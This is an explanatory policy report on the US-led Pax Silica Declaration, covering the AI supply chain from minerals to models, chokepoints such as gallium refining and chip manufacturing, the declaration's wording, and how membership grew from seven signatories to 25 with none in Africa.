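# Pax Silica, Africa and South Africa's neutrality on AI

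## How an AI supply chain works and why governments compete over it

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of everything that artificial intelligence runs on, from metal ores to finished AI models. Its founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, is not legally binding. The first governments signed it in Washington on 12 December 2025. By August 2026, the declaration had 24 signatories on four continents but none in Africa, Fanie van Rooyen reported for the South African technology site TechCentral. South Africa, a major mining country, had just helped to found a rival organisation led by China. It called itself neutral and said it would work with both American and Chinese suppliers, judging each arrangement on its merits.

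How AI is made determines what a country gains or loses by staying outside a pact like Pax Silica. An AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI: minerals, refining, energy, chips, data centres, networks, models and applications. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts five technical layers and treats minerals, electricity, water and labour as a wider chain around them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts eight layers, starting with raw materials. Rhodium's broader version fits Pax Silica better because the pact covers minerals and energy as well as chips.

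### From the model back to the mine

An AI data centre is a warehouse of computers, most of which contain chips built for the large amount of arithmetic that AI needs. Its customers pay for the output of a model, a program that has learned from large quantities of data to answer questions, write software or recognise images. According to Rhodium Group, American developers released 45 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 31, while no other country reached ten. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. However, Chinese companies give away many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese models made up 41% of all downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, a leading site for such models, compared with 31% for American ones. A government that lost access to American models would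 therefore still have good ones to use, but it would need machines to run them on, and it would have far less choice of those.

The United States held about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China about 15%, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Rhodium. The estimate is old and the market changes quickly, but spending since then gives little reason to think the gap has closed. American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, up from five times as much in 2022 and 2023.

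The data centre reaches its users through mobile masts, optical fibre and undersea cables. Neither side dominates all three. Firms from the United States and its partners laid nearly 90% of new undersea cable between 2020 and 2024. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018, and they had 40% of the world market for optical transport equipment in 2024.

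Electricity is the hardest input to transport, so a data centre has to draw it from a nearby grid or build its own plant. Rhodium projects that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the figure for the United States. That lead shrinks if the data centres run Chinese hardware, because Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable one from Nvidia, the American chip designer, to do the same computing. On that basis, China's surplus is equivalent to about 110 gigawatts. The United States faces long queues for grid connections, slow permits and a shortage of equipment.

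The building holds racks of servers, the individual computers. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble much of the world's supply. Each AI server pairs its processors with high-bandwidth memory, a type of chip that supplies data fast enough to keep the processors running. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, control roughly 85% of the market for this memory, and Micron of the United States has the rest.

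Before a chip can go into a server, a packaging plant has to seal it, connect it to its memory and test it. Taiwan does this work close to its chip factories, and more than 300 companies there cover every step from design to testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Malaysia also has decades of experience in packaging and testing, and the World Bank cites it as an example of a country that used this less advanced work to move towards designing its own chips.

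Chip manufacturing is highly concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, held a record 72.5% of the contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to figures from the same market researcher in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. Production of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, is even more concentrated, with about 90% in Taiwan by the Stimson Center's estimate.

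Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that developers use to train models, and Nvidia's products alone supply 60% of the computing power behind leading AI, according to an annual survey that the Taipei Times (2026) summarised. The specialised software for designing chips comes from the United States and its partners.

Chips and the equipment used with them require many metals. Manufacturers start with thin slices of silicon and add traces of gallium, arsenic, indium or phosphorus to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Copper and cobalt form the wiring. Capacitors contain tantalum, hard drives contain rare-earth magnets, and the glass core of an optical fibre contains germanium. African mines are important at this stage of the supply chain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, Rwanda 16% and Nigeria almost as much.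 Together, these three countries, none of which has signed the declaration, mined more than four-fifths of the total.

China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in Rhodium's count. It makes about 79% of the world's germanium. It also refined an estimated 760 tonnes of indium in 2025, compared with 180 tonnes in South Korea, according to the US Geological Survey's *Indium* (2026).

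### Chokepoints, and why a refinery can matter more than a mine

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers, and so little prospect of replacing them quickly, that whoever controls it can hold up everyone further along the chain. Even a tiny market can be a chokepoint if buyers have no alternative.

The best-known bottleneck in chip manufacture is the machine that prints the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds it, and each one costs $220 million or more. The United States and its partners restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. China's SMIC has produced 7-nanometre chips, but it struggles to make more advanced ones without too many being defective. TSMC of Taiwan has more than 11 times as much capacity for those more advanced chips as SMIC and Huawei together have for 7-nanometre chips.

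Restricting supply at a chokepoint also gives the targeted country a reason to develop alternatives. Sales at China's five largest makers of chip equipment have grown by 36% a year since mid-2024, while the leading foreign suppliers' sales in China have slipped. Supply can also be cut off without any government intending it. Chip factories need helium, and the war in Iran forced Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, to halt production in 2026.

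Gallium is the clearest mineral example. It makes some chips faster and more efficient. Almost nobody mines it directly, and refiners instead recover it while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves and sent 81.5% of its bauxite exports to China in 2022. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium. Beijing imposed export controls on the metal in August 2023 and banned all sales to the United States in December 2024, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026). By early 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the *Global Critical Minerals Outlook*, published in July by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

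Guinea's position shows the difference between mining and refining. Mining takes ore out of the ground, while refining separates out the wanted metal and purifies it until a factory can use it. One country's refineries can process ore from many countries, and concentration tends to rise with each step. China mines around 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90% of them and makes almost 95% of the finished magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Geology explains only part of this concentration. In 2023, China held between 20% and 52% of world reserves, depending on the mineral, but accounted for as much as 98% of production, according to a US Geological Survey study of China's mineral industries (2026).

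Some other countries are building refineries, and rare-earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025. But the IEA found that a refining project outside the dominant country costs 20% to 150% more to build, sometimes even more, and about 50% more to run. Equipment is also scarce. For the purest grades of gallium, one or two specialised suppliers serve the whole world outside China. The agency expects that by 2035, refineries in newer locations will be able to process only two-thirds of the rare earths mined there. Unless that changes, new mines may end up supplying Chinese refineries.

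*AI's Political Impact*, a later chapter of the World Bank's report, concludes that mining rarely gives poorer countries bargaining power unless they can also process what they mine. That seems right as a general rule, but a country with a large enough share of an ore can still push up prices by restricting exports, even though it cannot supply a chip factory with ore alone. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted its cobalt exports, the price rose by around 130%.

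### Licences, money and declarations

Governments compete over the AI supply chain because they fear being cut off from it and because they want customers for their own technology. When another country builds on one power's chips and software, that power can spread its costs over more buyers, and its technical rules become more likely to be the standard. Governments pursue both aims with a fairly small set of tools.

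An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a buyer abroad. Licensing gives governments leverage because officials can approve a sale, delay it, attach conditions or refuse. The United States has been adding controls on advanced chips and the means of making them since 2018. Export rules can also apply to companies in other countries. In October 2025 China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to trade goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule until November 2026. The United States has made some trade deals conditional on the other government aligning with American export controls, which Rhodium Group interprets as an implicit bar on Huawei's AI chips.

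Financing new supply works more slowly. A company that wants to build a germanium refinery in Canada, for example, will have higher costs than its Chinese competitors. They could cut their prices the week it opens, so a bank will hesitate to lend. An offtake agreement gets round this problem. A buyer signs a contract for the refinery's future output, sometimes with a guaranteed minimum price, and the owner can show the bank where the revenue will come from. A government can be that buyer, back the buyer, or add a low-interest loan of its own. Rhodium suggests this approach for germanium, with demand coming from the big data-centre companies, which need huge amounts of optical fibre. These contracts can also shut out other countries and companies, because they reserve the output for one group of buyers for years ahead.

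Rich countries committed around $65 billion of public finance to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but the IEA warns that payments lag far behind commitments.

The third tool, the declaration, is much the weakest on paper. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, as Ng (2025) noted in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law. It can still affect how governments use the other two tools. An official weighing a chip licence or a loan guarantee has to judge which countries are reliable partners, and can use the list of signatories as a guide. Ministers and investors also meet at summits, where they can arrange binding contracts.

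Some money has been promised under the pact. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended, with the agreement of Congress, to put $250 million into a fund for extracting and processing minerals. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that at a summit in June the department announced $50 million in foreign assistance and a scheme called Pax Pass to ease the movement of valuable AI goods. Van Rooyen concludes in TechCentral that countries outside the pact risk missing out on the capital, chip allocations and processing deals that follow it. That forecast is reasonable but so far unproven. The sums are small next to $65 billion, and neither shows that any government lost a licence or a loan because it had not signed.

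It is also hard to tell whether signing the Pax Silica declaration brings a country American chips and money. *AI's Political Impact*, a World Bank paper, found that signatories tend to depend on the United States for defence and trade already, so any chips and money they receive may result from those older ties. Nor is a signature necessary for a major deal with Washington. Taiwan, whose factories the United States cannot do without, attends Pax Silica meetings but has never signed the declaration. In January 2026 it concluded a trade agreement with Washington under which Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries.

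## December 2025: what the Pax Silica Declaration says

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, convened the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. He had been in the job since October and had earlier written a book about technological rivalry with China. The name he chose for the initiative combines "pax", Latin for peace, with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips.

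Seven governments signed the declaration: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry published the full text the next day in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025) that the signing took place at the start of the meeting, so diplomats must have settled the wording beforehand. Bean reported in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that experts and officials privately described the preparation as extremely rushed.

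The United States had also invited the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to a briefing note that Australia's foreign ministry released under freedom-of-information law. Both attended without signing, but the UAE signed a month later.

The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants it published the day before the summit, then credited it in a fact sheet with "guest contributions". Canada, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had the same guest status. Helberg denied that Taiwan had been sidelined, Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said its officials had joined the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, and that Washington did not want to duplicate talks it was already holding with Taipei. Those talks led in January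 2026 to a separate document in which Taiwan agreed to the principles of Pax Silica, the Taipei Times reported. The EU signed the declaration in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Published accounts of the summit disagree about who signed the declaration. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* omits Israel, CEPA's *Pax Silica* includes the UAE, and Bean includes the Netherlands. The official accounts are more reliable here. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing* (2026), Helberg named the same seven signatories as the Australian and Japanese governments did, and he listed the Netherlands, the UAE and Taiwan separately as participants.

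### What a signatory undertakes

The declaration is about 500 words long, and much of it lists what the governments "affirm", "recognize" or "believe". For instance, they recognise that AI is reorganising the world economy and that a reliable supply chain is indispensable to their security. Stating a belief does not commit a government to do anything. The declaration does not use the word "shall", which usually marks an obligation in a treaty.

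The broadest practical clause covers the stages of production. Signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on software, advanced AI models, networks, computing and chips, advanced manufacturing, transport, the refining and processing of minerals, and energy. Encouragement is a weak commitment, and the clause names no projects, partners or dates. The list is explicitly open-ended but does not include mining. The Declaration mentions critical minerals in only one other place, where it says AI will increase demand for them. The text therefore applies more clearly to a country with a refinery than to one that only exports ore.

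Private companies are supposed to do most of the work. The governments "believe in mobilizing" them and "seek scalable approaches" that combine the strengths of their countries' leading firms. They also support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors. In January 2026, at the think-tank event *Pax Silica* (Hudson Institute, 2026), Helberg said that governments would remove regulatory hurdles and create incentives, and companies would run the projects.

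The signatories "believe" that economic security requires reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers who follow fair market practices. The declaration does not set a threshold for what counts as excessive, or a cap on dependence. Helberg said at Hudson that the group could discuss "dependency caps" and lower them over time, which would give the clause some substance. The clause is not limited to dependence on China, so read literally, it would also apply to a country that bought all its AI chips from Nvidia.

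The sentence on access probably matters most to a government deciding whether to sign. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is the closest the declaration comes to a promise, but it commits them only to try. The declaration does not define "trusted partners". Signing does not guarantee that status, though a signatory would naturally assume it had it, and a country that stays out could still qualify.

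The access clause marked a change in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The UAE, India and Singapore were in the second tier and objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the new clause as a reversal and says it had no licensing requirements attached as of March 2026. But the clause does not waive existing requirements either, so companies in signatory countries that needed an American export licence before the declaration still needed one afterwards.

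The trade clauses address the price-cutting that makes banks wary of new refineries. The signatories object to "non-market practices", which roughly means state support for producers who would otherwise have to cut back. They say these practices result in overcapacity, where factories can make far more than buyers want, and dumping, where producers sell the surplus abroad at unfairly low prices. The signatories "understand the importance" of addressing such practices and "believe" that coordination is essential. They go slightly further in saying that they "intend" to strengthen cooperation, including through "complementary actions as appropriate", but each government can decide which actions, if any, are appropriate. The declaration does not provide for a common tariff or a joint investigation. Helberg acknowledged at Hudson that there was still a long way to go on anti-dumping, although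 he thought the other governments accepted the need to talk about it.

In the same sentence, the signatories say they intend to cooperate on investment security, which usually means checking who is buying a country's ports, networks or technology companies. The Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has "enhancing" instead of "cooperating on", but neither verb creates a duty.

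The declaration's language on protecting sensitive technology is weaker still. Governments "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. The word "respective" leaves every country with its own rules, so a signatory does not adopt the American list of controlled chips. The declaration does not mention export controls by name. The signatories had also not agreed on what they were protecting. At Hudson, seven weeks after the summit, Helberg still described a common understanding of "sensitive technology" and "critical infrastructure" as something for future conversations. He wanted to avoid, for example, waking up to the news that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port.

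Finally, signatories "seek to build and deploy" networks they can trust, including data centres and fibre-optic cables. American officials probably mean networks without Huawei or ZTE, but the clause does not list banned suppliers or set a test for trust.

The declaration has no budget or secretariat. It also has no procedure for admitting new members, so in practice a government needs an invitation from Washington. Helberg said at Hudson that the United States was "involved in everything" and that other countries wanted it that way. The declaration has no exclusivity rule either, so a government that signed on 12 December could have ordered Huawei routers days later without breaching it. American officials nevertheless claimed in the summer of 2026 that signing was incompatible with some other memberships.

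It might still have faced consequences for doing so. Helberg described his approach to partners as "trust but verify" and said Washington was asking them to implement specific and "pretty strict" standards. None of those standards are in the declaration. To know what Washington expects of it, a government therefore has to look at the bilateral talks as well as the text.

### Why officials and analysts read it as aimed at China

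The word "China" does not appear in the declaration. The State Department's fact sheet called the initiative a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others". At Hudson, Helberg said it was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy".

He had been much blunter in December. In remarks to Politico that Asia Times reprinted, he said that no existing group allowed its members to discuss "how we compete with China in AI". He wanted the members to align their economic security policies to block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, by preventing China from buying ports and transport corridors. He also said that the declaration committed the signatories to a process for aligning export controls and screening foreign investment, which is a considerably stronger claim than its wording supports.

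The complaints in the text also fit China better than any other country. Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks* notes that many readers saw the references to overcapacity and dumping as veiled criticism of China's position in critical technologies. In the same Hudson conversation in which he denied having a China strategy, Helberg complained of "a country" with a long record of dumping and said China's export controls had made companies start to care about their suppliers.

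NE Global printed a harsher version of the declaration in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* and presented it as the final text. It is more likely to be a draft from before the signing, since the Australian government's official copy is milder at almost every sensitive point.

| Subject | Version printed by NE Global | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
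| Surplus production | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Whose non-market practices | those "of third countries" | unspecified |
| Whose access to sensitive technology | that of "countries or entities of concern" | unspecified |
| Networks to build | "only" trusted ones | trusted ones |

If this was a draft, somebody removed nearly every phrase that pointed to a particular opponent. The obvious motive would be to make signing easier for governments that trade heavily with China, but the negotiations are not public. American officials did not change their own language, and Helberg still spoke of "coercive dependencies" in his January briefing.

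Washington was not trying to end its own trade with China, however. In the week of the summit, it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to Chinese customers. Helberg defended the decision in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, arguing that to win the AI race, America had to spread its technology widely as well as invent it. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, quotes a more critical description from Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The criticism is fair, because a partner that gives up Chinese business for the pact has reason to ask why American companies need not do the same.

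### How Washington chose the first seven

Helberg told reporters in December that the United States judged possible members on whether they shared its geopolitical priorities and what they could contribute to the supply chain. In January he listed the founders' contributions. Japan had advanced manufacturing, South Korea made chips, and Singapore was a logistics hub. Israel offered cybersecurity and chip design, Australia had minerals, and Britain had AI research, including DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns.

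Most of these countries already had close ties to Washington. Australia had a bilateral agreement on critical minerals, and Japan signed a second document on the eve of the summit. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to recent memorandums on minerals, shipbuilding and technology.

Singapore, the only founder from Southeast Asia, shows how the two criteria worked together. It accounts for about 10% of all chip production, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). An American company opened a chip plant there in 1968, and the government set up its own manufacturer in 1987. Amazon, Google and others have since invested billions of dollars in its data centres and cloud computing. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called the country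 a "trusted node", citing its governance, regulation, capital markets and infrastructure.

Malaysia also had a strong industrial claim, having packaged and tested chips for decades, and Vietnam was trying to become a hub for semiconductors and data centres. Anant Shivraj of Boston Consulting Group told Ang that other countries in the region still lacked infrastructure and had their talent spread too thinly. He added that the first wave favoured countries that could anchor "long-term control, governance, and security". That suggests a useful industry was necessary for an invitation but not enough.

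CEPA argues that political alignment counted for more than industrial weight in the choice of partners. It notes that neither Singapore nor Israel controls a significant chokepoint, while Germany, with its growing chip industry, was absent and Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign. The argument is persuasive for Germany but weaker for the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Dutch government was invited but chose not to sign, despite continued American overtures, according to the Atlantic Council. Taiwan had its own channel to Washington.

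Political alignment did not necessarily require distance from Beijing. A journalist at Hudson asked Helberg whether mineral-rich countries with good relations with China, such as Indonesia and Kazakhstan, were too much "on the fence" to join. "Probably not", he answered, because minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. He also warned that anyone who applied a "purity test" to partners would quickly run out of friends.

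### The case for the pact and the case against it

Supporters point out that no country has every stage of the supply chain. A new chip factory is a poor investment without a secure supply of gallium, as is a gallium refinery without a customer, so each investor waits for the others. If the governments concerned meet together, they can at least find out who is planning what and support matching projects at the same time.

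Earlier American initiatives dealt with the stages separately. The Minerals Security Partnership mainly brought together buyers of minerals, according to Helberg. The Atlantic Council sees the single framework as an improvement, because a country could previously be a favoured partner for one stage and a second-class one for another. It also thinks that the pact selects members for what they can do, and that an offer to build a common economic order is more attractive than a demand to stop doing business with Beijing. In January, Helberg put the group's share of the world's chip-manufacturing capacity at roughly 76%, though he gave the figure from memory.

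Members may also gain things they could not get alone. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor whom Ang interviewed, thinks the pact gives Singapore, which has almost no natural resources, some protection against supply shocks and a place in US discussions of joint ventures. Asia Times argues that Japan and South Korea can use the pact to support their existing industrial plans. Japan is backing Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce the most advanced chips from 2027, and South Korea plans ten new chip factories. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* calls the initiative "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" and considers the vagueness an opportunity for Australia, if it acts soon.

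Critics make two different complaints, one of which is that the pact is too weak to accomplish much. Bean pointed out that the governments announced no private projects, specific incentives or working mechanisms at the summit. He added that factories, mines and undersea cables often take five to ten years to pay off, while the Trump administration had three years left and kept changing its tariffs. He wanted Washington to make commitments of its own, such as a 20-year offtake agreement between the Department of Defense and a gallium plant in Canada or Australia. He was more favourable after the second summit in June 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, he lists the common criticisms, including that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best-placed grouping of its type.

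The other complaint is that the pact could work too well for the United States. Bertrand (2026), in *The Pax Silica Con*, calls it a cage that keeps partners dependent on American technology and unable to develop their own. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pax Silica' and Pursuit of Greenland*, sees imperial ambition in the name because it echoes *Pax Romana*, the peace Rome imposed on its empire.

The name is weak evidence, but Helberg's remarks are stronger. "We want everyone on the American stack", he said at Hudson, and he described a supply chain in which minerals leave Africa, go to refineries in places such as South Korea and end up with American customers such as Nvidia and Apple. The access clause is consistent with those remarks, since it offers partners the use of advanced technology but does not mention helping them make it. The Atlantic Council found that foreign companies also appear ineligible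 to join the groups of firms that sell complete AI systems under the separate American AI Export Program.

The declaration does not make dependence a condition of signing or require signatories to buy American, and Japan's spending on Rapidus shows that a founding member can keep building its own industry. But Japan had money, engineers and established suppliers before it signed. A country without them would have less to bargain with, and the cage argument is more convincing for such a country. The Atlantic Council, which is broadly sympathetic to the pact, argues that members still depend on mineral producers outside the group, and that memorandums will not solve this problem if companies keep extracting raw materials in those countries and processing them elsewhere. It proposes a fund to build refineries in the producing countries.

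## January to August 2026: from seven signatories to 24

Qatar signed the declaration on 12 January 2026, a month after the founders, and MeriTalk counted it as the eighth signatory. The UAE followed on 14 January. Both countries have large state investment funds and cheap energy for data centres. Signing also put Qatar in the same group as Israel, although the two are deeply hostile to each other. Helberg said in February that Qatar and Israel had never signed the same document before, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

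India signed on 20 February during the AI Impact Summit, which it was hosting in New Delhi. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the occasion suited a pact that was always more about AI than chips. It points out that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once.

The largest group joined in the week of the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Italy might have joined then too, but a public row between President Trump and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had put its accession in doubt. Italy sent an observer to the summit, according to The Star's *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026), and signed five weeks later in the southern port of Brindisi.

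The table below lists the accessions in order. The third column shows each economy's relevant strengths, not its pledges, because the declaration does not require a signatory to contribute anything in particular. The dates for the UAE, India and Sweden come from a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the pact, and Norway's comes from Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026). Finland and the Philippines probably joined between Sweden and Norway, since the March article does not list them.

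| Date in 2026 | Signatory | Main strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Qatar | Natural gas, helium, capital | 8 |
| 14 January | United Arab Emirates | Capital, energy, AI companies | 9 |
| 20 February | India | Software and chip-design engineers | 10 |
| 17 March | Sweden | Ericsson's network equipment | 11 |
| March to May | Finland | Nokia's network equipment | |
| March to May | Philippines | Nickel, chip packaging, land for an industrial hub | 13 |
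| 6 May | Norway | Renewable electricity, a cool climate for data centres | 14 |
| 23 June | Germany | Chip factories, industrial machinery | |
| 23 June | Greece | Shipping | |
| 23 June | Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines | |
| 23 or 25 June | European Union | A large market, public money for chip factories | 18 |
| 25–26 June | Argentina | Lithium | |
| 25–26 June | Chile | Copper, lithium, rhenium | |
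| 25–26 June | Costa Rica | Experience in assembling and testing chips | |
| 25 June | Kazakhstan | Critical minerals, energy | |
| 25–26 June | Panama | The canal | 23 |
| By 26 June | One more, discussed below | Unknown | 24 |
| 31 July | Italy | Chips, advanced manufacturing | 25 |

The June group brought more mining countries into the pact. Australia had been the only founder that Helberg described as a supplier of minerals. Chile mines 23% of the world's copper and more than 46% of its rhenium, and is the second-largest producer of lithium, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In March, Chile had already agreed to separate consultations with Washington on critical minerals.

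Kazakhstan, which also belongs to China's rival organisation, stated what it wanted in return for joining. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan to refine raw materials at home and make parts for batteries and semiconductors, rather than only exporting the raw materials. The country's digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, also expected investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets. The declaration promises none of these, so Kazakhstan will have to obtain them through separate deals.

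### Why the counts differ

Helberg gave the total as 24 on 26 June, in an interview for IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August, the latest figure available. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026) records that Italy signed on 31 July, which explains the difference. TechCentral's figure of 24 for August was therefore probably one signature out of date.

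Sources disagree on whether nine or ten governments joined in June. Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, announced nine when he opened the summit, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026), and Jewish Insider names the nine in the table. But the State Department's list, published a day later, had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Ten is more likely to be correct, since 14 earlier signatories and ten new ones make 24. Perhaps one government signed after Landau spoke. Neither MLex nor Jewish Insider identifies the tenth, but TechCentral's report that no African government had signed by August rules out an African one.

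Other published lists do not settle the count. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* appears to reach 24 by including the UAE twice. Jewish Insider's total of 22 would make sense if it left out the United States. Sources also differ on when Greece joined, though this does not affect the total. The March Wikipedia article and the Kazakh government both treat Greece as an earlier member, which would explain why Doolpa called Norway the fifteenth. Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026) and most accounts of the summit give 23 June as the date it joined.

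The 25 signatories are 24 countries and the EU. The European Commission signed only for matters within the EU's powers, according to Decode39's *Italy picks a side on AI. Rome joins the U.S.-led Pax Silica*, so member states have to sign for themselves to become signatories. Six have done so: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Estonia became an observer in June. The Lithuanian government's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a cabinet paper of 28 August, proposed that Lithuania join, arguing that signing would attract investment and help the country's laser industry enter chip supply chains.

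The EU took months to agree to sign. Startmag, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that member states approved signing only after the US reassured them, and that eastern members in particular wanted guarantees about supplies of AI chips.

The total does not include Taiwan. Taiwan and the United States issued a separate joint statement from the sixth round of their regular economic dialogue in late January, where Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin led the Taiwanese delegation. The two sides also discussed drone parts, critical minerals and tax barriers to investing in each other's economies, the Taipei Times reported. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for full membership.

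None of the governments in the table has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the separate bilateral statement was probably meant to spare them from signing beside it. Helberg had hinted at this in December, when he asked a Taiwanese reporter for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". Taiwan still took part in the June summit as a non-signatory, sending a deputy minister.

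Africa is the only inhabited continent without a signatory. TechCentral says the signatories are on "four continents", which is correct if the Americas count as one continent, alongside Asia, Europe and Oceania. If North and South America are counted separately, the number is five, because Costa Rica and Panama are in North America and Argentina and Chile are in South America.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

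At the June summit, Washington offered governments a second text to sign. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* reproduces it in full. The text is about 350 words, even shorter than the declaration, and sets out three priorities.

The first is regulation. Endorsers "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and sell AI systems. The second is cooperation on supply chains, including joint research to expand energy infrastructure and "produce critical minerals". Endorsers also say they will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The third is private investment. Endorsers want venture capital to cross borders more easily, and they intend to help companies build data centres and develop both open and closed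 models.

The AI Opportunity Statement differs from the declaration mainly in subject. The declaration concerns trade between countries, specifically who supplies whom and how to respond to dumping, and does not call for changes to how governments regulate AI at home. The AI Opportunity Statement does, though gently, and it omits the declaration's complaints about overcapacity and excessive dependencies. A government that trades heavily with China might therefore find the statement easier to endorse, while one planning strict AI laws might find it harder.

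Even the passage on regulation is open to interpretation. Germany and Italy are bound by the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, but were still able to endorse the statement because it does not name any rule that an endorser should repeal or avoid. Helberg was clearer about the intention, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

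His own government was restricting access to AI that same month. The National reported that the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals because of a risk that the models could be compromised. The order also covered citizens of Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". For partner governments, the episode is a warning that Washington could still withdraw a product from its closest allies, despite the declaration's promise to "endeavor" to provide access.

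The phrase about exporting "our AI stack" makes sense for South Korea or the Netherlands, which sell essential parts of the supply chain, but a country that makes few of those parts would probably buy the joint exports rather than sell them.

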